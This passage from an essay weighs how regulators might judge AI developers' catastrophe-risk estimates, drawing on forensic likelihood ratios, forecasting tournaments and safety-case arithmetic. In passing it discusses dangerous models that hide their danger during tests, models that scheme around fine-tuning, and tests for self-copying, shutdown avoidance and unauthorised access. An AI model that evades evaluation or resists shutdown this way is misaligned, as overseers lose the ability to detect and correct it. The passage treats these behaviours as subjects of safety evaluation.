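The judgment "dismayed, if not enraged, leading forensic scientists across the globe", according to *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012). Many of them signed a statement on how to evaluate evidence, and Berger, Buckleton and colleagues expanded it into a reply to the court in *Evidence evaluation* (2011).

Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but thought the court's preferred wording was worse than a number. Saying that a shoe "could have made" a mark is consistent with any other shoe having made it. They compare this to the case of Barry George, whom a jury convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. On appeal it emerged that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.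 An expert could truthfully have said that the particle "could have come" from the gun, and jurors would have wondered why the prosecution mentioned it if it meant nothing.

Redmayne and colleagues also defend the database. A sample can be useful even when it is a tiny fraction of the population, as when pollsters predict elections from about 1,000 voters. People suspected of crimes may buy different shoes from everyone else, which could make the laboratory's database a better comparison than national sales. The expert had also claimed only moderate support. They think the court should have asked whether the data were good enough for that conclusion rather than good enough in general.

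That seems the right question, and the answer favours the expert in R v T more than AI developers. His assumption about wear came from judgement, but leaving it out would only have lowered the ratio from 100 to 50, whereas a single unchecked guess can change a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe a thousandfold.

### Whose likelihood ratio

A perfect database wouldn't answer the objection that Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, raised. They are statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Bayes' rule describes how one person should change their mind, so for a juror it is:

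juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

An expert who offers a ratio to the court seems to propose something else:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer argue that Bayesian theory does not support the second equation. A likelihood ratio consists of probabilities, which are the personal judgments of whoever assigned them.

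People who accept the same laboratory results can still arrive at different ratios, because "someone else did it" covers many scenarios, and the bottom of the ratio is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose fibres from a crime scene match a suspect's jumper. They would also match 1 in 1,000 jumpers in the town, but 1 in 10 of those worn by his workmates. An expert might think that, if the suspect didn't do it, there is a 1% chance that a workmate did, which gives a ratio of about 500. A juror who has heard about a feud at the factory might put that chance at 50%, which gives a ratio of about 20. If this juror used the expert's ratio, they would overestimate the strength of the evidence, even though the laboratory made no mistake.

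Experts must also choose a statistical model, and several models may fit the data. Lund and Iyer say that listing one's assumptions makes a calculation transparent but doesn't show what results other reasonable assumptions would have produced. They want experts to calculate the range of those results.

### Fifteen pieces of glass

Their main illustration is a textbook problem about a broken window. The data are ten measurements of the refractive index (how strongly glass bends light) for glass from the window and five for glass from a suspect's clothes. All fifteen lie between 1.51840 and 1.51850. To find the likelihood ratio, an analyst has to know how much the index varies within one window and how common these values are among windows in general.

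The textbook assumed that measurements within a single window follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a fixed width. For windows in general, it used a curve smoothed from 2,269 earlier measurements. Three different amounts of smoothing gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72.

Lund and Iyer asked what other curves the data allowed. They took 49 measurements from a single window and accepted any curve that stayed inside a 95% confidence band around them. They then arranged the possible assumptions in a "lattice", in which each strict assumption sits below the looser ones that include it. A bell curve, for example, is one kind of symmetric curve with a single peak. For each assumption they worked out a range of ratios, and the ranges together make what they call an "uncertainty pyramid", which gets wider as the assumptions get looser. An earlier draft, by Lund and Iyer (2016), gives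 these figures:

| Assumed curve for one window | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 17 | 12,800 |
| Any symmetric curve with one peak | 0.3 | 16,600 |
| Any curve with one peak | 0.06 | 279,000 |
| Any curve that fits the data | 0.0000000000075 | 164,000 |

The last row includes all the curves in the other rows, so its highest ratio should be at least 279,000. It is lower because Lund and Iyer tried only some of the possible curves. The fragments are powerful evidence that the glass came from the broken window if the ratio is at the top of the last row's range, and overwhelming evidence that it didn't if the ratio is at the bottom.

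The bottom row exaggerates how much reasonable experts would disagree. With only 49 measurements, the band allows some very odd curves, and Lund and Iyer concede that an analyst might find one of their curves for windows in general unrealistic. But even the bell curve allows ratios that differ by a factor of more than 700, while the textbook's three results differ by less than a factor of three. An expert who makes small changes to one favourite model will therefore report much too little uncertainty, and so will a developer that tests its risk estimate this way.

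A second example, with simulated fingerprints, is closer to the problem of events that nobody has seen. A computer scored the similarity of 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers, and no pair scored above 36. When two prints score 37, the likelihood ratio has a lowest plausible value but no highest one, because nobody can tell from the data how rarely different fingers would score that high. A developer whose test has never passed a dangerous model would have the same difficulty saying how strong the evidence from a pass is.

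### Replies from the ratio's defenders

NIST publicised the article with an example in which two experts both reason correctly but give a jury likelihood ratios of 50 and 500. It later changed the headline to make clear that it was not making a recommendation itself. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) report that someone used the argument in an Australian case within 11 days of publication.

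Their reply, *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, calls the argument a straw man. They agree that the second equation is indefensible, but say that nobody recommends it. In their account, the expert explains the ratio, lawyers challenge it, and jurors accept, reject or adjust it as they form their own view. They also say that a ratio describes what someone knows, so it has no true value from which an expert's answer could deviate.

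The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think jurors must reach their own conclusion, and both approve of checking how much a ratio depends on its assumptions. Gittelson and colleagues say experts already explain their assumptions in court. The expert at T's trial didn't, though that trial took place years before their paper. Lawyers who don't understand the statistics can also miss a problem in cross-examination. A regulator could have its own statisticians rerun a developer's calculation with different assumptions.

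Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) argue that any sensible measure of evidence has to depend on the likelihood ratio. Their argument, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, doesn't need Bayesian decision theory. Suppose some evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if not. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as a fair coin landing heads, halves these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.05. The value of the evidence should stay the same, because the coin has no bearing on guilt. The difference between the two probabilities falls from 0.7 to 0.35, but their ratio is still 8. Only measures that depend on the ratio alone stay the same whatever irrelevant fact is added.

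This is a good argument for reporting evidence as a ratio, but it assumes the values 0.8 and 0.1. Lund and Iyer worried mainly about where such numbers come from and who has to accept them.

Defenders of likelihood ratios disagree about whether experts should use them without adequate data. Gittelson and colleagues call the idea that adequate data are required an "age-old misconception". They say that even an expert with only experience to go on should ask how probable the findings are under each side's account, and that a court is entitled to the best available evaluation, even though a perfect one is unattainable. Morrison (2017), in a response to NIST's press release, also calls the argument a straw man but rejects ratios based entirely on untested judgement. Morrison thinks a jury's reason for relying on a ratio should be that the method behind it has performed well on cases with known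 answers, under conditions like those of the case.

Gittelson and colleagues are persuasive about how experts should think. An expert without data who asks both questions will at least notice evidence like the particle in George's pocket. But Morrison's condition is a better guide to how much weight someone else should give the expert's answer, because a juror can follow the reasoning and still not know whether such reasoning is usually right.

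### Error rates

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had made a similar demand in 2016. It wanted evidence of how often forensic methods give wrong answers. For methods that rely on human judgement, this meant "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose origin only the researchers know and count the mistakes. PCAST concluded that false matches by fingerprint examiners could be as common as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It found no adequate studies of whether examiners can link a print to a particular shoe by the shoe's wear and damage. By PCAST's standard, the Court of Appeal was wrong to think that experience could replace data in cases like T's.

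*The logic of forensic identification gets some airtime* (CSIDDS, 2017) quotes a paper in which some forensic scientists objected that PCAST had ignored advances in the logic of inference. Lund and Iyer add that error rates also involve judgement, because someone has to decide which test comparisons resemble the case at hand.

Error rates and likelihood ratios are compatible, since a black-box study can supply both the numerator and the denominator of a likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* divides the share of same-gun pairs that examiners call a match by the share of different-gun pairs that they call a match. If these were 80% and 1%, the ratio would be 80. The ratio wouldn't depend on how many of the pairs in the study came from the same gun.

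The most recent dispute is about this conversion. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, calculated ratios from examiners' verdicts in error rate studies, and Morrison (2025) published a commentary on that proposal and a similar one. By Morrison's 2017 standard, a ratio averaged over many examiners and many kinds of sample can mislead when the examiner is unusually poor or the bullet unusually damaged. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that endorse the likelihood ratio itself. Nobody has settled how much testing an expert's ratio needs before a court should rely on it.

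### The prior inside a developer's figure

Defenders of the likelihood ratio want experts to report the strength of the evidence and leave the prior to the court, not to tell a jury how likely the defendant is to be guilty. But a developer that reports a risk of 1 in 20,000 is reporting a posterior, which already includes the developer's own prior. A regulator that accepts the figure adopts more of someone else's opinion than Lund and Iyer feared jurors would, so the usual defence of expert ratios doesn't apply.

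Suppose that 5% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass a certain evaluation. A new model passes. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18 in favour of safety. Three people who accept this ratio can still end up far apart:

| Prior probability that the model is dangerous | Posterior after the pass |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | About 5.3% |
| 10% | About 0.6% |
| 1% | About 0.06% |

The highest posterior is more than 90 times the lowest, and all of that difference comes from the priors. A regulator who saw only the final figure couldn't tell how much of it came from the developer's prior.

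### Reporting the ratio alone

A developer could instead report only the likelihood ratio of 18 and let the regulator choose the prior. Outside the criminal courts, *Honey authenticity* similarly proposes that laboratories checking honey for fraud report a likelihood ratio with an agreed verbal equivalent and leave out the prior because it is subjective. An AI regulator could add a chart like Finkelstein and Fairley's, so that officials could see the posterior for any prior they thought reasonable.

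The regulator wouldn't always need a precise prior. Suppose it will approve a model only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1%. With a likelihood ratio of 18, that requires a prior below about 15%, so officials who disagree about whether the prior is 2% or 8% can still agree to approve. If the prior were 30%, the regulator would ask for more evidence.

The regulator's prior would be as subjective as the developer's, but the regulator could publish one prior for a class of models and apply it to every company. Developers then couldn't gain an advantage by being more optimistic. Officials would also have to defend the prior they set, instead of leaving the hardest judgement to the company that wants to sell the model.

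A ratio on its own can also sound more conclusive than it is. Aggadi and colleagues imagine a search through 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired a bullet. A match with a ratio of 10,000 gives only about a 9% chance that the matching gun fired it. Similarly, if a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, a ratio of 1,000 in favour of safety still leaves about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is dangerous, which is 50 times a limit of 1 in 50,000.

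The developer would still have to define "dangerous" and "safe". In Morrison's example, witnesses saw a blond offender and the suspect is blond. That match is much stronger evidence in Beijing than in Stockholm, so a jury has to know which population the expert assumed. A developer could similarly inflate its ratio by comparing its model only with crude, obviously dangerous models that almost always fail the test. Someone would also have to estimate how often a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe.

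### Where the 5% would come from

Examiners can practise on bullets from known guns, but nobody has a collection of naturally dangerous AI models to test. A developer could instead train models to have a dangerous ability or aim and count how many pass the evaluation. If 2 of 40 passed, the pass rate would be 5%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the 90% pass rate for safe models is right, the likelihood ratio could be anything from about 5 to about 150. The 90% is also uncertain, because estimating it requires models that the developer knows to be safe.

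Testing more models would narrow the interval, but those models might not resemble the ones the regulator is worried about. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous model. One kind behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and passes 1% of the time. The other hides its danger during tests and passes 90% of the time, as often as safe models do. If about 4.5% of dangerous models are of the hiding kind, the overall pass rate for dangerous models is 5% and the ratio is 18. If 20% are, the pass rate is nearly 19% and the ratio drops to less than 5. This is the same problem as with the workmates' jumpers. Testing more models made by the developer won't solve it unless they include the two kinds in the right proportions.

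A report without a prior for danger can therefore still contain a subjective probability about which kind of danger to expect. The regulator should ask the developer to state that probability, how it made the test models and how many passed. If the developer can't make test models, as may be the case for some ways of losing control of a model, the 5% pass rate for dangerous models will be somebody's judgement. Gittelson and colleagues would let an expert offer a likelihood ratio based on that judgement, while Morrison and PCAST would want it tested first. A regulator that has to decide anyway can at least try other pass rates. With a prior of 10%, pass rates for dangerous models of 5%, 20% and 50% give posteriors of about 0.6%, 2.4% and 5.8%, and only the first is below a limit of 1%.

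## Whether estimates of rare events can be checked

If a safety case relies on someone's judgement of how often dangerous models would pass its tests, a regulator will want to know how often that person is right. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, but the people who estimate those risks also make other forecasts about AI that can be checked within months. Some parts of a catastrophe estimate can be checked just as quickly.

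### How to score a forecaster

Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 80% on five of the days and 20% on the other five, and it rains on four of the 80% days and one of the 20% days. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since it rains as often as they said it would, but the second's forecasts are much more useful for planning.

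Scoring rules capture this difference by attaching a penalty to each forecast. The Brier score uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with the sign reversed. An 80% forecast of rain on a wet day therefore costs 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.22 under the logarithmic score. These are the averages for the ten days:

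| Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the lowest average penalty they can expect by stating the probability they really believe. But for small probabilities, the penalties hardly differ until the event happens:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
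| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.0000000025 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 9.9 |

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect overestimates of rare events by scoring forecasts. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is 1 in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They estimate that to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

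The numbers are so large because G's mistake is rare and carries a small penalty. F and G differ on only 1 event in 100. On those events, the mistake adds an average of 0.000033 to G's Brier penalty, or 0.00000033 averaged over all events. *Automated Oracle*, by the blogger accelxr, gives typical Brier scores on one forecasting benchmark of about 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) and 0.121 for the general public. That gap is 75,000 times as large as the one between F and G.

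Luck hides such a small gap. In the thought experiment F and G answer different questions, and either might get the easier set. The number of forecasts each needs is roughly

2 × (1.645 × spread of the penalties ÷ gap between the averages)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. Brier penalties in this setting have a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.2, which gives about 2 trillion forecasts. Logarithmic penalties have a spread of 0.5 and the gap is 0.000025, which gives about 2 billion. So Narayanan and Kapoor's trillion is about right and their hundred million is some 20 times too low, because they worked out how the count grows as G's floor shrinks and left out the constants. The correction strengthens their case.

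The number of forecasts needed depends far more on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99 out of 100, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. F then needs only about 100,000 forecasts under either rule. About 1,000 of these concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an organiser could leave out the rest. On those 1,000 questions, G's forecasts imply 10 events, and about 5 happen.

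Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That is true of records built on ordinary questions, but a contest designed to detect the habit could do so if someone can find 1,000 suitable questions about independent events. A thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail this year would provide much less information, because one financial crisis could cause hundreds of them to fail.

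Checking smaller probabilities takes more questions. If G's floor were 1 in 1,000, the organiser would need about 11,000 events less likely than that. A floor of 1 in 20,000 would require more than 200,000. The questions would also have to come from other fields, such as bank failures or volcanic eruptions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The person's record on elections is not a good reason to believe the claim about aliens.

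A regulator has more reason to worry about a developer that understates a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the logarithmic score penalizes this severely, and that the penalty is infinite if an event given a probability of zero then happens. But the penalty comes only after the event. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe for each of its models, and the true chance is 1 in 200. It would have to release about 600 models before the chance of at least one catastrophe, which would reveal the mistake, reached 95%.

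### What forecasting records cover

Forecasters as a group have a very good record on questions that resolve. *The knowability of the future* found that market probabilities were highly calibrated across about one million prediction-market contracts, which covered twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), more detailed analyses found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. An average over a million contracts can easily hide errors in a small group of them.

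Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be answered quickly. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to criticism from Nassim Taleb and others, write that the research needed such questions because it was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, and that assessing extreme risks was never its goal. In their account, Taleb's side would rather have many false alarms than miss a risk to the whole system, and a regulator of frontier AI might well share that preference.

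### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply forecasting methods to catastrophes ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They first forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuasive ones. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the medians, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the quartiles:

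| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Only 29 AI experts answered this question, compared with 88 superforecasters. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about half of all the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the tournament, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

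The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. Hadshar explains that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better, so their scores may not be a reason to trust lower estimates. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, this method also rewards the people who expect it.

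The tournament also asked for the probability of human extinction by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 1 in a million and the AI experts' was 1 in 5,000. If humanity has not gone extinct by then, the superforecasters' median will have the better Brier score by about 0.00000004, but nobody will be able to tell from that difference which group understood the risk better.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them. They support this explanation with their finding that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts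 about the distant future but not about the near future.

### A gap of 250 times

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the 11 worried participants began with 25%, which is the 250-fold difference that Lohn set out to explain. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Some of that movement did not come from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

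Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

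The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30% for several severe outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in population or wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, but a regulator who compared the two groups' figures for 2100 could easily think they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous.

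### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI models actually achieved:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
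| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all the questions, though, the experts' accuracy was nearly identical to the other group's. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so always predicting "no" earns an almost perfect score on them.

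Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views about long-run risk. This is the most important result for a regulator, because it means that a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is currently little help in choosing between risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%. A link could still appear when the next large set of questions resolves in 2030, since there were only thirty-eight questions and the differences in accuracy between groups were small.

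The superforecasters' answers to a follow-up survey suggest that their underestimates of AI progress are only limited evidence against their low figure for extinction. Those who answered the survey had given a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100 during the tournament. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they gave a median of 1%. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Even if fast progress had settled the disagreement about timing, the two groups' estimates of the risk that follows would still have differed sixfold.

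### Newer panels and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of AI experts repeatedly over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in all forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The wording of such surveys needs as much care as their statistics. The institute revised its report after a reader found an error in how it had framed a question that involved predicting other people's answers, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

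*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander cites this as one example of a pattern in which top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. A single example would prove little, since events with a 5% probability should happen 1 time in 20. Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, where the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the hacking tests in SaferAI's ransomware model.

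AI models now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached that conclusion in July 2026. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far too small to rule out luck. Some of the AI forecasters' accuracy may come from the market prices they were shown, since *The copier line* found that none of 527 entries on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown.

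An AI system could answer 100,000 questions for much less than people would cost, so a contest between F and G is no longer absurd. But someone would still have to find enough rare events with known outcomes. Alexander adds that in tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one event is if another happens. Most steps in a risk model are questions of this kind.

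### Cooke's method

Records can also help an analyst decide how much weight to give each expert. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which the analyst mixes questions about the risk with "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time. Over 20 seed questions, about 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

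The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. An expert whose results are 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An expert whose results are 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half the true answers outside the stated range, scores about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor. The second expert's opinion about the real risk would then get almost no weight, regardless of the expert's reputation.

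In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested Cooke's method of weighting experts on 33 studies. They couldn't check the experts' answers about the real risks, so they set the weights using most of the seed questions, whose answers were known, and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combined calibration with how narrow the ranges were. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and the plain average was somewhat better calibrated. Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, had found no reliable advantage on held-back questions in an earlier set of 14 studies.

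These results support Cooke's method for problems where narrower ranges are worth a small loss of calibration. A regulator that fears rare disasters may not accept that loss. The seed questions also have to resemble the question being estimated. A developer could test its cybersecurity experts on next year's ransomware losses or benchmark scores, which would be good preparation for estimating AI's effect on ransomware. For extinction, the 2022 tournament suggests that accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold similar views about long-run risk, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would change the group's estimate little.

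### Steps that resolve early

An analyst can also break a catastrophe into steps and check those that resolve. Hadshar quotes part of Carlsmith's calculation, which runs to 2070:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
| --- | --- |
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but attractive to use | 40% |
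| Some of it seeks power in unintended ways, with damage of perhaps more than $1 trillion | 65% |

The product of the four probabilities is about 14%. Anyone can observe the first two steps as AI develops. If both turned out to be certain, the product would rise to 26%, but those observations would not test the last two probabilities. If the last two were 4% and 6.5%, the product would be about 0.3% even with the first two steps certain, and no benchmark of AI progress could rule those figures out.

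Research can still provide early evidence about some of the later steps. For example, experimenters can measure how often models try to gain unauthorised access in a test environment, which bears on the fourth step before any system has caused a trillion dollars of damage. The sceptics in the 2023 study wanted this kind of evidence, saying that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, though theoretical arguments usually didn't. People would still have to judge how closely the test environment resembled the outside world.

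### A panel made of one language model

Barrett and colleagues tried to establish a track record for the judgements in a safety case by taking them from a language model that could answer test questions first. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each simulated expert gave a probability, saw a summary of everyone's answers and tried again, for up to five rounds or until the answers were close together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

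Barrett and colleagues tested the simulated panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after 1 December 2023 because the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, although the human forecasts were often more recent and could draw on later news. The panel was wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more, but this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

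They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the hacking safety case:

| Defeater | Probability that it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers' own data make the evaluation unreliable | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
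| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

Across ten repetitions of the procedure, each figure typically moved by only 4 to 7 percentage points. That shows consistency, but all 50 experts are the same model, and running it again can't reveal a mistake it always makes. Giving more weight to experts who stick to their answers has a similar problem, because these weights, unlike Cooke's, don't depend on whether an expert was right.

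The test on Metaculus questions is also weak support for the eight figures. The panel favoured less extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without showing any ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a scoring rule measures both. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that tests on questions that have already resolved are also error-prone, because information about the answers can leak in. Above all, the Metaculus questions had deadlines and definite answers. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, so nobody could ever score the 71%. Seven of the eight answers fall within 11 points of each other, perhaps because the panel had little basis for distinguishing between such broad statements.

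Barrett and colleagues present the method as experimental and expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems in a real case. They would like to combine simulated experts with human ones. A developer could make the method more useful by rewriting each defeater as a question whose answer will become known, such as whether staff will take longer than a day to shut the model down in the next unannounced drill.

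### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can misjudge even things they do every day. In a 2025 trial, METR had programmers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had made them faster. METR measured a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR asked had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

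The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR published early results from a second trial with newer tools. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers kept out of the trial tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

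The finding about self-report has held up better. The programmers had plenty of experience, but they never saw how long the same task took both with and without AI, so they couldn't learn how accurate their estimates were. A developer's staff are in the same position when they estimate how much AI speeds up their research or how much a safeguard reduces misuse. METR could correct the programmers' estimates because it had a comparison group. A developer can test many of its own assumptions with similar trials, and a regulator has good reason to ask for those results instead of a staff survey.

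### Which parts of 1 in 20,000 could earn a record

The parts of a developer's estimate differ greatly in how soon anyone could find out whether they were right:

| Part of the estimate | When the answer arrives | What a record could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often a filter misses known kinds of dangerous request | Within days | A measured error rate |
| How well the next model will do on a hacking test | Within months | Whether the developer's forecasters are calibrated |
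| How much damage criminals do with AI in a year | After a year or more | Whether the risk model is badly wrong |
| Whether staff would shut a model down under pressure | After drills and a few real emergencies | Rough evidence from a handful of cases |
| Whether a model that escaped could cause a catastrophe | Perhaps never | Almost nothing |

A regulator could also partly check a developer's confidence in its own arguments by tracking the many smaller claims in a safety case, such as how soon monitoring will detect an attack. After a few years, it could compare the share of claims that had failed with the developer's stated confidence. The regulator would miss failures that nobody noticed, so the true share would be higher.

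No one can check the overall figure against outcomes in any useful time. Even if no model ever caused a catastrophe, it would take about 60,000 comparable releases to show with 95% confidence that the risk from each was below 1 in 20,000. At 100 releases a year, that would take about 600 years.

A regulator can still use the parts of an estimate that have records to make the remaining judgement less extreme. Suppose that a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, and that joint tests of the safeguards indicate a 1 in 500 chance of this. To meet a limit of 1 in 20,000, the developer must then argue that such a failure would lead to catastrophe less than 1 time in 40. Nobody can check that subjective probability directly. But forecasters have track records with probabilities of around 2.5%, so a regulator can at least find out how well the people who supplied it judge probabilities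 of that size.

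## Whether very small probabilities survive the arithmetic of a safety case

Dividing a tiny probability into larger ones makes the parts easier to check, but the developer still has to combine them. If a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, the developer can multiply their failure rates, and the risk shrinks quickly. If the argument for safety requires several claims to be true, however, doubts about those claims add up and lower confidence in the argument.

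### Seven parts at 99.3%

In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues worked out how fast this happens for one claim in their hacking safety case, that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within a day, staff have to update the safety case within five days, and the model has to go offline within one more day. Each step depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim, which is an assumption needed for the evidence to count. Another side-claim is that the three steps together are enough, which brings the total to seven parts.

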